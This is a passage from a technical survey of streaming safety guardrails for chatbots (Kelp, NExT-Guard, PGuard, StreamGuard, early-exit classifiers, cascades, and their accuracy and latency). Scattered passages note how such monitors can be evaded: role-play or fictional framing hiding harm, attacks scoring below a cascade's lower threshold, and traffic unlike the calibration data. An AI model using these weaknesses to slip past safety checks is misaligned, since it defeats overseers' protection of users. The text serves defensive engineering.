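### Kelp's memory

A classifier that is accurate at the last token may still be wrong at earlier ones. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built their own version of ShieldHead and counted a response as unsafe if it flagged any token. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, its F1 was 0.33 under this rule, compared with 0.59 when only the last token was used.

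A hidden state can draw on all the earlier text, but the chatbot learned to compute it for predicting the next token, not for keeping a record of harm. If the poaching answer closes with a reminder about the law, the last hidden state may mostly reflect the reminder. Kelp, a 20-million-parameter add-on from a research group at Alibaba, therefore keeps its own memory of the response. For each token it does the following:

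1. It compresses the chatbot's hidden state into a shorter vector.
2. It compares this vector with the old memory s_(t−1) and computes an update gate u_t, a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
3. It computes a candidate memory c_t from the new vector and part of the old memory. A second gate decides how much of the old memory to include.
4. It mixes the two: s_t = (1 − u_t) s_(t−1) + u_t c_t.
5. A final layer turns s_t into a safety score.

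When the gate is 0.1, the memory keeps 90% of its old value, while at 0.9 the new token replaces most of it. Kelp sets the starting memory by summarizing the prompt before the response begins.

The Kelp paper presents this as an approximation of a differential equation, with an extra step that extrapolates the latest change to anticipate rising risk. In live use, that step adds only 1/2,048 of the change, so Kelp behaves almost exactly like a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard network design for processing sequences.

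Kelp also has to learn from labels on whole responses. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_ends + a × L_change + b × L_fall

L_ends trains the network to score the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten to match the response's label. L_change penalizes any difference between neighboring scores, and L_fall penalizes a drop in the risk score. For a harmful response, a single rise from safe to unsafe gives the lowest loss. The loss is the same wherever the rise happens, so the network can use the hidden states to locate where the harm begins. However, a response that is harmful from its first word gets ten wrong labels.

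Neither the memory nor the loss was enough alone, as these F1 scores on the WildGuard prompts show:

| Version | Verdict at the last token | Flag at any token |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Probe with the new loss | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Memory with an ordinary loss | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Kelp (memory and new loss) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The memory made the final verdict much better. But the ordinary loss trains only that verdict, so the earlier scores could still be wrong.

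The team created StreamGuardBench, a benchmark of 268,000 prompt–response pairs, for these tests. Ten open models answered prompts from four safety datasets, and Kimi-K2, a large language model, labeled the answers. A native guardrail tested on this benchmark reads the hidden states of a chatbot processing its own answers, as it would in use. In older datasets the responses usually come from other models or from people, so the chatbot is processing text it didn't write.

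Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.56 on the WildGuard prompts when any token could trigger it, but it had not been trained on this benchmark's labels, whereas Kelp had trained on part of each dataset. RoBERTa, a text encoder with 125 million parameters, is a fairer comparison because it also needs training before it can classify safety. It scored 0.77, so the gain from Kelp's approach is closer to 7 points than to 27. In a test of the complete system, a refusal replaced every response that Kelp flagged, which cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%.

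### NExT-Guard's ready-made features

*NExT-Guard* dispenses with token labels and with training a classifier. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to make hidden states easier to interpret, and many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts. NExT-Guard's developers looked for features that are more active in unsafe conversations. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every sample conversation and computed

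s_j = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (standard deviation in unsafe + standard deviation in safe)

The method keeps the features with the highest s_j, typically 32 of them. During generation, the risk score at each token is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by the feature's s_j. For example, a feature that averages 2.0 in unsafe conversations and 0.4 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2, has an s_j of 2.0. If its activation at some token is 1.5, it adds 3.0 to the score. The method still needs labels for whole conversations, a threshold, and an autoencoder already trained for the model.

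*TrajGuard* (2026) describes another method that doesn't use a trained safety classifier. It tracks how the chatbot's hidden states change during generation to detect signs of a jailbreak.

NExT-Guard reports an average response F1 of 84.3 on three datasets, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming guard it tested. That result comes from reading the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which is itself a guard model, so an operator would still have to run a second network. The paper also tests the ordinary chatbot Qwen3-8B and reports F1 scores of about 80 to 85 in its middle and late layers. Early layers scored roughly 20 points lower.

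NExT-Guard did much worse when PGuard's developers tested it on Qwen3-8B. Its response F1 averaged 0.634 over eight datasets, and it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless responses in two tests of over-refusal. Official settings were not available, so the developers had to choose the threshold themselves, and a different one might have reduced the false alarms.

Part of the gap comes from the datasets. In the PGuard tests, NExT-Guard still scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on the three datasets its developers had used, but only 0.40 on WildGuard's responses and 0.18 on XSTest's, most of which are safe. A guard that flagged everything would score 0.73 on BeaverTails, where 57% of responses are unsafe, so the original tests could show little about false alarms.

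### How PGuard reads a response

*PGuard* comes from the same Alibaba group as Kelp and also leaves the chatbot, or backbone, unchanged. It reads three layers instead of one, because the clearest signs of harm can appear at different depths for different tokens. An initial round of training selects the layers, which are 20, 24 and 28 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. At each token, PGuard gives every layer a score and turns the scores into weights:

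(g_1, g_2, g_3) = softmax(w·h_1, w·h_2, w·h_3)

x_t = g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + g_3 h_3

h_1 to h_3 are the token's hidden states at the three layers, and w is learned. If the scores were 1, 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the middle layer would contribute most to x_t. The weights may be quite different at the next token.

PGuard has three versions, which differ in what they do with x_t. The stateless version classifies each token's x_t by itself. The second version keeps running averages of the hidden states at several speeds:

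m_t = α h_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1), with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

The larger λ is, the longer the average remembers. As an invented example, suppose one entry of the hidden state rises from 0 to 1 for a ten-token passage and then returns to 0:

| Value of the running average | λ = 10 tokens | λ = 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the passage | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 50 tokens later | 0.004 | 0.06 |

The fast average shifts more with each new value than the slow one does, but the effect fades sooner. An attention step compares the current x_t with all the averages to set how much of each to use.

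The third version is a GRU with the same kind of gates as Kelp. It adds the current token's features to the memory just before classification, so strong new evidence affects the result immediately even if the memory changes slowly.

Both kinds of memory are small. On the 9-billion-parameter backbone, each conversation needs about 0.09 MiB for the running averages or 0.002 MiB for the GRU, whereas the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model needs about 56 MiB of cache for a 500-token response. However, the running-average version also needs up to 2.7 GiB of temporary GPU memory.

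PGuard is trained on whole conversations in which several segments each have their own label. In the poaching answer, the opening about the law could be a safe segment and the first instructions an unsafe one. The loss applies only to selected tokens near the end of a segment, where its meaning is clear, so an ambiguous word halfway through a sentence gets no label. Labeling segments takes less work than labeling every token and locates the harm more precisely than one label for the whole response.

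PGuard can score every token, but in its main accuracy tests it scored only every tenth token. Between scores, it still updates the running averages and the GRU at each token and skips only the final classification. At 50 tokens a second, the longest wait for the next score is nine tokens, or 0.18 seconds.

Each score consists of 29 probabilities, one for each category of harm, and each category has its own threshold. For text responses, the thresholds for the running-average version on Qwen3.5-9B range from 18% for physical attacks on infrastructure to 96% for drug crimes. An operator therefore can't compare danger across categories by comparing their probabilities.

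### What memory adds

Memory improved average response F1 on all four backbones that the team tested:

| Backbone | Stateless | Running averages | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 0.819 | 0.839 | 0.857 |

Adding memory gained 2 to 6.5 points, while a much larger backbone hardly helped the stateless version. Memory helped more with responses to prompts that included images, where F1 on the 9-billion-parameter backbone rose from 0.644 to 0.772 with running averages and to 0.798 with the GRU.

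Memory made less difference for prompts. On questions about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the stateless version did best on the 9-billion and 35-billion backbones, while the running averages did best on the other two. On the 9-billion backbone, the stateless version scored 0.833, compared with 0.789 for the GRU and 0.773 for the running averages.

Memory also makes verdicts steadier. In one dataset, about 93% of the samples that the running-average versions flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the stateless versions. An operator who requires many unsafe verdicts in a row would therefore miss more harmful responses with a stateless version. The developers give no figure for the GRU.

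Memory also reduced false alarms on the 9-billion-parameter backbone, where the share of harmless responses that PGuard wrongly flagged in the over-refusal tests fell from 6.4% without memory to 4.2% with running averages and 4.4% with the GRU. Steadiness alone does not guarantee accuracy, because an average that changes slowly also prolongs a false alarm.

Some recent models include an extra transformer layer that drafts future tokens to speed up generation. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reuses this layer to classify text, which is another way to give a small classifier more context. The layer can attend to earlier tokens through its own key–value cache, and the developers train only 16,000 to 20,000 parameters for each task.

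On Qwen3-8B, even stateless PGuard scored 18 points higher than NExT-Guard, so most of PGuard's advantage does not come from memory. SIREN, which trains small probes on many layers, scored 0.737 on Llama 3.1 8B. The developers left ShieldHead and Kelp out of the comparison. Kelp is the more serious omission because its memory closely resembles PGuard's GRU. Without Kelp, nobody can tell how much PGuard gained from reading several layers, from segment labels or from its 229,000 text training samples, more than half of which come from the company's own data.

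### The case for a separate text guard

Kavumba and colleagues object that a native guardrail needs access to a model's hidden states and works only with one architecture and one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). A company that uses a chatbot through a commercial service normally receives only text, so it can't install PGuard. StreamGuard reads text, so it can check any chatbot.

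An operator who runs its own model has the access these guardrails need, but must fit a new one whenever the model changes. According to *PGuard*, this applies even when the new model is from the same family. Training Kelp on 9,000 examples took only about an hour, and training ShieldHead on Llama 3.1 8B took less than an hour.

The examples don't have to come from the new model either. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp for one chatbot on responses from other models, it did almost as well as when they trained it on the chatbot's own responses. For Qwen3-8B, responses from Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as its own, but those from Llama 3.1 8B worked noticeably worse. Mixing responses from several models reduced the gap. An operator can therefore reuse old training data, but still has to retrain, recalibrate and retest the guardrail.

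A harder problem is that a native guardrail can detect only what the backbone's hidden states reveal. The choice of backbone matters. On questions about hazardous biology, the three versions of PGuard had F1 scores of 0.07 to 0.26 with Qwen3-8B and 0.25 to 0.55 with Qwen3.5-9B. PGuard's developers suggest that elaborate role-play or a fictional framing might hide harm from it. A jailbreak that misleads the chatbot about a request's purpose might also mislead a classifier that relies on the chatbot's hidden states. The developers tested PGuard only on fixed collections of jailbreaks, not against attackers who adapt to it.

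A text guard also has blind spots, but they seem to differ partly from a probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small separate classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, and that the two picked up complementary signals. Combining them can therefore protect better than using either alone.

Developers of a text guard can also adapt the entire network to the task. Before each conversation, HaloGuard 2.0 reads a one-paragraph definition of safe and unsafe responses and a list of 27 categories (Lenin et al.). A native guardrail could receive such instructions only through the chatbot's own prompt, where they might change the chatbot's answers.

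For an operator who runs one model for months, fitting a native guardrail is a modest amount of work, and it saves more computation with every conversation. An operator who offers five chatbots and replaces them often would have to maintain five versions of PGuard, each with 58 thresholds for text alone. A single text guard could cover all five and would work with a new chatbot immediately.

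## Can easy cases get a shorter check?

Most responses in an ordinary service are plainly safe, so an operator can save computation by giving the easy ones a shorter check. Early exit shortens the check within a single classifier, while a cascade skips a second check that takes more computation. A stop rule instead cuts the chatbot's answer short, which doesn't reduce the computation needed for each verdict.

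### Leaving the classifier partway

An early-exit classifier has classification heads at several depths, not just after the last layer. With 28 layers and extra heads after layers 14 and 20, it would work like this:

1. The text passes through the first 14 layers, and the head there computes a probability for each label.
2. The software takes the highest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence.
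3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, say 0.95, the most probable label becomes the verdict and the other 14 layers never run.
4. Otherwise the computation carries on from the same hidden states to layer 20, where the software repeats the test.
5. A text that is still uncertain there goes through all 28 layers, and the last head decides.

If 80% of texts exited at layer 14 and the rest ran through all 28, the average would be 16.8 layers, a saving of 40%. A language model that writes its label as text doesn't need extra classification heads to exit early. As *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) explains, the software can apply the model's ordinary output layer to the hidden state at any depth and compare the scores of only the permitted labels.

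The difficulty is choosing the threshold. A confidence of 0.95 does not guarantee that 95% of such verdicts are right, and early heads are usually less accurate than the last one. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, set the threshold with risk control, a statistical method that keeps the added error within a chosen limit. The operator collects n calibration texts, runs the full classifier on all of them, and counts for each candidate threshold how many early verdicts differ from the full ones. This needs no human labels. If d verdicts differ, the threshold is acceptable when

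(d + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest share of changed verdicts that the operator will tolerate. The added 1 in the numerator allows for an unlucky calibration sample. With 999 calibration texts and a limit of 1%, invented results might look like this:

| Threshold | Changed verdicts | (d + 1) / (n + 1) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31 | 3.2% | No |
| 0.90 | 12 | 1.3% | No |
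| 0.95 | 8 | 0.9% | Yes |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.3% | Yes |

The operator picks 0.95, the lowest acceptable threshold, because it lets the most texts leave early. The limit then holds on average over possible calibration samples. Jazbec and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for, say, 90% of calibration samples but requires a higher threshold.

Both versions assume that live traffic resembles the calibration texts, but people trying to get past a guard will deliberately write texts that don't. The limit on changed verdicts is also an average over all responses. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a classifier could stay within a 1% limit and still change the verdict on every unsafe response. An operator who cares about missed harm should therefore calibrate on unsafe responses separately.

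### What the tests of early exit found

Khan and Tiwari tried early exit on the classifier they had compressed, which has 28 layers. They compared it with simply removing the top six layers, and counted how many answers differed from the full model's:

| Method | Average layers, familiar data | Answers changed | Average layers, exam questions | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove six layers | 22 | 0.9% | 22 | 9.1% |
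| Exits at every depth from 14 to 27 | 22.8 | 0.7% | 27.0 | 0.0% |
| One exit at layer 20, confidence rescaled | 20.4 | 0.8% | 26.3 | 0.0% |

With the raw confidence, early exit saved fewer layers than the fixed cut. On familiar data, it saved more only after the confidence at layer 20 was rescaled, and then by just 1.6 layers, not counting the computation for the extra head. The results on the exam questions are more encouraging. About 95% of the familiar texts exited at layer 20, but only about 21% of the exam questions did, so on unfamiliar material the classifier mostly ran to the end and lost speed instead of accuracy. The shortened model stayed fast but kept making mistakes.

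Confidence at layer 20 only weakly predicted which answers would change. Khan and Tiwari measured an AUROC of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.78 on the exam questions. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen unchanged answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen changed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The gap between the full model's top two answers was a better predictor, at 0.90 and 0.81, but computing it requires running every layer.

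The familiar data came from tasks such as routing support tickets, judging sentiment and sorting hardware failures. None of the decisions were about safety. The tasks had between 2 and 12 possible answers, which makes confidence scores hard to compare across tasks. A guard with two or three labels might do better.

In one study of noise removal, most of the benefit of an early-exit network seems to have come from training it at several depths, and little from choosing the depth case by case. *Does Per-Frame Early Exit Pay?* (Laroche and Miccini, 2026) tested a network for hearing aids and headsets that varies how many of its three main blocks it runs for every 16 milliseconds of sound. It beat small fixed networks trained from scratch, with a speech-quality score of 2.72 against about 2.60 for the same computation. But when Laroche and Miccini cut fixed-depth networks out of the early-exit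 network and fine-tuned the output heads, the advantage shrank to less than 0.01. On a microcontroller, a fixed network with one wide block was faster and scored higher than one of the early-exit versions (1.36 milliseconds and 2.76, against 1.47 milliseconds and 2.72).

This evidence comes from another task, and the recordings were nearly all speech, with few pauses that the network could process with almost no computation. A chatbot's traffic contains many more easy cases, so early exit could save more computation there.

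Few published studies test early exit inside a guard model. The closest example Kramár and colleagues mention is a 2025 system by Oldfield and colleagues that runs a sequence of probes, each using more compute than the last.

Early exits would also leave gaps in a streaming guard's cache. If token 59 exits at layer 14, layers 15 to 28 have no keys and values for it. When token 60 needs the full depth, the guard must either run without those entries or go back and compute them, which cancels the saving. Laroche and Miccini had a similar problem and left the memory of skipped blocks out of date, with almost no loss of speech quality. This might hurt a guard more, since the tokens that exited early could contain the context that makes a later instruction dangerous.

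### Adding a costlier check

A cascade uses separate classifiers, so a case that moves on pays for both. If the cheap check escalates a share e of all cases, the average cost is

cost = cheap check + e × costly check

The saving depends on the size of the first classifier and how often it escalates. Khan and Tiwari tested a cascade in which a 16-layer classifier passed uncertain cases to the full 28-layer one. It averaged 25.7 layers per case, so it escalated about 35% of cases. Removing six layers from the full classifier would have used less compute.

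A cascade works much better in Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt. This made attacks harder to disguise but took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they put a model about a third of the size in front of an updated version of that classifier. The small model checks all traffic and passes the roughly 10% it flags to the larger one.

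If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, this cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Shrinking the larger classifier further would therefore have saved little. In the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score combines both classifiers:

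z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's raw score is 3 and the larger classifier's is −2, z is 0.75, so the larger classifier can weaken a strong alarm from the probe without cancelling it.

The team paid people to attack each system, and counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
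|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger one | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the single classifier's computation, but not all of this reduction comes from cascading. The step from 150 to 27.8 is a 5.4-fold reduction, and the updated larger classifier would have given a 3-fold reduction without a lightweight check in front of it.

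The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial on live traffic in December 2025. It is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the two systems just before it. The final system would refuse about 500 queries in a million, and the earlier cascade about 360. These figures include justified refusals, so the final system's rate of wrongful refusals is lower than 0.05%. The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the last three systems, but they show no sign that cascading weakened protection.

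### Escalating only the uncertain cases

In both of Anthropic's cascades, every flag from the cheap check leads to a second opinion. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for prompts about cyberattacks in which the probe settles the clear cases in both directions. It has two thresholds:

| Probe's score | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The prompt passes |
| Between the thresholds | A Gemini model reads the prompt and decides |
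| At or above the upper threshold | The probe's flag stands |

Only prompts in the middle band go to the Gemini model, so obvious attacks skip that check. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The share of cost can be smaller than the share of prompts because test prompts ranged from a sentence to about a million tokens.

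"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. Escalating more prompts lowered the error up to a point, then raised it. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Kramár and colleagues measured errors on test sets and report no refusal rate for live traffic to compare with Anthropic's.

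A cascade that sends fewer prompts to its larger model may still be slower than running that model on every prompt. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a cascade that screens prompts, many of them legal and compliance questions in Chinese. Its first stage, a classifier based on word statistics, runs on an ordinary processor and takes 38.9 milliseconds, most of it spent preparing the text. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.70, the prompt goes to a 322-million-parameter model on an AI accelerator, which takes only 21.8 milliseconds.

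In a live test, the cascade escalated 7 of 130 prompts and took 41.6 milliseconds on average, almost twice as long as the larger model would have taken on every prompt. The slowest 5% of prompts took at least 76 milliseconds, compared with 23 for the larger model alone, because an escalated prompt waits for both checks. The cascade still makes sense if accelerator time is scarce, since 95% of prompts never use the accelerator. But for an operator who wants speed, the first check also has to be fast.

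### What the cheap check misses

When a costly check sees only flagged cases, it can remove false alarms but can't find anything that the cheap check passed. The recall of the whole cascade is

recall = recall of the cheap check × share of its correct flags that the costly check confirms

The second factor is at most 1, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its lightweight check. A cascade with a middle band, such as the Gemini cascade, has the same limit at its lower threshold, because an attack that scores below that threshold passes without review.

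*PGuard* reports a cascade that shows the effect. PGuard, running on the chatbot Qwen3.5-Flash, scores everything and passes flagged items to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that reasons before it gives a verdict. On a set of jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, the cascade raised F1 from 95.16 to 96.72. Precision rose from 95.16% to 98.33%, while recall stayed at 95.16%. The smallest counts that fit the published percentages are these:

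| | PGuard alone | YuFeng-XGuard alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items flagged, of 62 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe items flagged | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| F1 | 95.16 | 92.91 | 96.72 |

The review removed two of three false alarms and recovered none of the three misses, all of which were responses. YuFeng-XGuard confirmed all 59 of PGuard's correct flags and also found 59 when run alone, so both guards apparently missed the same three responses. Running YuFeng-XGuard on everything in this test would not have caught them either. The cascade's inability to recover misses would matter more if the two guards made different mistakes.

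The cascade seems to save a lot of computation on ordinary traffic. PGuard flagged about 61 (0.215%) of roughly 28,600 harmless responses to everyday instructions, so the more compute-intensive guard had to read only those. After that review, the cascade blocked 16 responses, or 0.056% of the total.

Other traffic would send more cases to the heavier guard. The versions of PGuard built on Qwen3.5-9B flagged about 5% of harmless responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With traffic like that, the heavier guard would receive more than 20 times as many cases, though still far fewer than all of them.

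To catch more unsafe responses, the operator has to lower the cheap check's threshold and pay for more reviews. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and the costly check confirms 90% of the unsafe responses it sees and wrongly confirms 10% of the safe ones:

| Cheap check | Responses escalated | Unsafe responses stopped | Safe responses wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of unsafe and 5% of safe responses | 585 | 81 of 100 | About 50 of 9,900 |
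| Flags 98% of unsafe and 15% of safe responses | 1,583 | 88 of 100 | About 150 of 9,900 |

A false positive rate of 15% is acceptable when a flag only triggers another check, but it would be intolerable if every flag ended an answer. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set their small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. On a streamed response, the operator can likewise escalate at the lightweight check's first unsafe verdict and apply a stricter stop rule to the second check. The lightweight check also runs again at every later token, so it may still catch a response that it passed at the onset of the unsafe text, after more of that text has appeared.

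Misses are hard to measure in live use because nobody reviews the responses that the short check passes. The operator can send a random sample of them to the full check, but the sample has to be large. In the first row of the table, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged responses are unsafe, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one unsafe response.

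## How much delay do guardrails add, and does it fit a live conversation?

Developers report the speed of their guards in different units, which makes the published figures hard to compare. Five kinds of measurement are common:

- Time per verdict runs from the moment the guard receives text to the moment it returns a label. The user notices it only if the text has to wait for the label.
- Added time to first token is the extra wait before the answer starts.
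- Added time per token builds up over the answer. Half a millisecond per token comes to 0.15 seconds over 300 tokens.
- Lost throughput is the drop in the number of tokens that a server produces per second for all its users together. It mainly costs the operator money.
- Extra computation is also a cost. A guard on its own processors can add a lot of computation without delaying anyone.

The test conditions vary as much as the units. The hardware in this table consists of NVIDIA graphics processors:

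| System | Result | Hardware | Software and load | Text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 2.4–9.5 ms per verdict, on average | One H100 | Hugging Face library, 100 runs per model | 1,024 tokens, after a prefix of 1,024 |
| Kelp | Under 0.5 ms more per token, on average | L20 and H20 | Hugging Face library | 1,024 tokens, after a prompt of 1,000 |
| PGuard | At most 3.56% more time to first token, 3.07% more time per token and 2.89% less throughput | One to four L20Z | SGLang serving software, 8 requests at a time | 512 tokens, after a prompt of 2,048 to 8,192 |
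| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% more computation | An estimate of cost, not a timing | An estimate | Complete responses |

The percentage delay also depends on how quickly the chatbot generates tokens. Half a millisecond is 5% of the time Llama 3 8B took per token in StreamGuard's tests, but 0.5% of the time Llama 3 70B took.

### Keeping pace with the chatbot

A separate guard such as StreamGuard has to finish each verdict before the chatbot writes the next token. To see whether it can, Kavumba and colleagues divide the guard's average time per verdict, r, by the chatbot's average time per token, g:

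ρ = r / g

A guard with a ρ below 1 keeps up. All seven versions of StreamGuard do so with both chatbots:

| Guard | Time per verdict | ρ with Llama 3 8B (9.8 ms per token) | ρ with Llama 3 70B (99.2 ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.3 ms | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.50 | 0.05 |
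| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A smaller guard model can be slower than a larger one. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen guard is slower than the 1-billion-parameter Llama guard, probably because layers have to run one after another and the Qwen guard has 28, while the Llama guard has 16.

If ρ is above 1, more tokens reach the user while the guard is still working. Kavumba and colleagues estimate their number by rounding ρ up to a whole number and subtracting 1:

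extra tokens = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

This formula underestimates the lag for a guard that scores every token separately. Suppose a guard takes 12 milliseconds per verdict and the chatbot takes 9.8 per token. The formula gives one extra token. But the guard falls another 2.2 milliseconds behind with every token, so after 300 tokens it is 0.66 seconds, or 67 tokens, behind. To catch up, it has to process several waiting tokens in one run.

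The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard has only 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token with the smaller chatbot. Kavumba and colleagues apparently timed each model separately and divided the averages, so the result does not show that the pair would keep up on a busy server. But they used plain research software and expect specialized serving software to make both models faster.

### Running the check inside the chatbot

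A native guardrail should be much faster because it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, or about 140,000 times as many.

Measured delays are larger, but still small. Li, Wu and colleagues found that Kelp added less than half a millisecond per token. For a chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, that adds less than 2.5% to the time per token.

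*PGuard* has the most detailed measurements. Its developers ran each chatbot with and without the guardrail on the same machine, alternating the order over four rounds. These are the largest increases they found across three chatbots and three prompt lengths:

| Version | Added time to first token | Added time per token | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 1.54% | 1.78% | 1.73% |
| Running averages | 3.56% | 2.40% | 2.26% |
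| GRU | 1.38% | 3.07% | 2.89% |

The pattern is consistent with how the two versions work. The running-average version delays the first token because it has to compute its averages over the whole prompt. The GRU summarizes the prompt in one step but has to update its memory at every response token.

If the chatbot normally takes 0.3 seconds to produce its first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, PGuard would add 11 milliseconds to the first token and 0.6 milliseconds to each later one in the worst cases. A user would not notice either delay. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since the chatbot ran up to 0.9% faster with PGuard than without it in a few tests.

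Most of the delay that PGuard's developers removed came from coordination between processors rather than arithmetic. A server's main processor sends instructions to the graphics processor ahead of time. If the software stops to copy a risk score back to main memory, the next instructions arrive late and the graphics processor sits idle. When the developers moved the copying to the background, the GRU version's throughput loss fell from 2.9–4.1% to 1.2–1.8%.

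Computing scores only at intervals reduced the loss further, to about 1%. This made more difference for the running-average version, cutting the loss from 2.5–4.2% to 1.5–2.0%. An operator who wants a score at every token would therefore see a somewhat larger loss than the headline figures indicate.

The developers also compared the computation required on a fully loaded server, where running a guard takes capacity away from the chatbot. A second large guard model added up to 170% to the chatbot's own computation. Earlier native guardrails added 4–18%, and the GRU version of PGuard added 3.6% for text. The developers were measuring their own product, but the gap between 3.6% and 170% is far too large for small measurement errors to explain.

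### Counting computation instead of seconds

Sharma and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers add 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. They assumed full-length outputs, although the output classifier can stop a response early. Accounting for early stops would have changed the estimate very little, because the classifiers led to only 0.38% more refusals in ordinary traffic.

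An operator can use this overhead to estimate how many more processors to buy, but not how long users will wait. The team designed the output classifier to keep responses streaming without delaying the first token.

Anthropic's later system, which screens traffic with a probe before using a larger classifier, adds roughly 1% overhead, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. The figure is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. It fits the computation figures for the two systems, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

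*Exstill* also describes how OpenAI limits the delay from Safety Reasoner, a guard that takes time to reason. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs it in the background while the conversation continues. Running it in the background adds no wait for the user, who may however see unsafe text before the check finishes.

### Averages and slow cases

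An average can hide pauses that users notice, so engineers often report the median delay and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish.

NVIDIA (2026) reports tests of its Groq 3 LPX hardware with decision models, which return a single decision with probabilities instead of writing text. For decisions by Gemma 4 31B, the median delay on LPX was 11 times lower than on the comparison hardware, and the 95th percentile was 26 times lower. The 95th percentile on LPX was within 2% of the median, so on the comparison hardware it was about 2.4 times the median.

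NVIDIA is promoting its own product in this article, and the speed-ups come from an AI-generated summary at the top. The summary gives a 30-fold improvement for one model, but the main text gives at most 20-fold.

Slow checks matter more when a conversation needs many of them. If 5% of checks are slow, independently of one another, an answer with 15 sentence checks has a 54% chance of at least one slow check. According to NVIDIA, a single session with an AI agent could need tens or even hundreds of decisions, because the operator may want to check every message and tool call. With 100 checks, at least one slow check is almost certain. If the agent had to wait 0.2 seconds for each, the checks would add 20 seconds.

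Independent tests are less common than tests by vendors. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026), Cyril and two colleagues at Red Hat compare the safety, cost and latency of Jev, a decision model, with those of Red Hat's own guardrails. Red Hat chose the test conditions, so an operator deciding between them should repeat the comparison on its own traffic.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers guards from several companies. The firm partnered with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards, but says its analysis was independent. It timed each guard on the same 450 prompts, sent one at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. The results measure how long a guard takes to screen a user's message, but not whether it can screen a response as it streams, because the firm did not test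 responses.

### What the timings leave out

A guard that runs on another company's servers adds network delay. Artificial Analysis ran nearly all of its guards on local machines but reached OpenAI's moderation model over the internet. Only OpenAI's result includes network time, so a longer delay would not prove that the model itself is slower.

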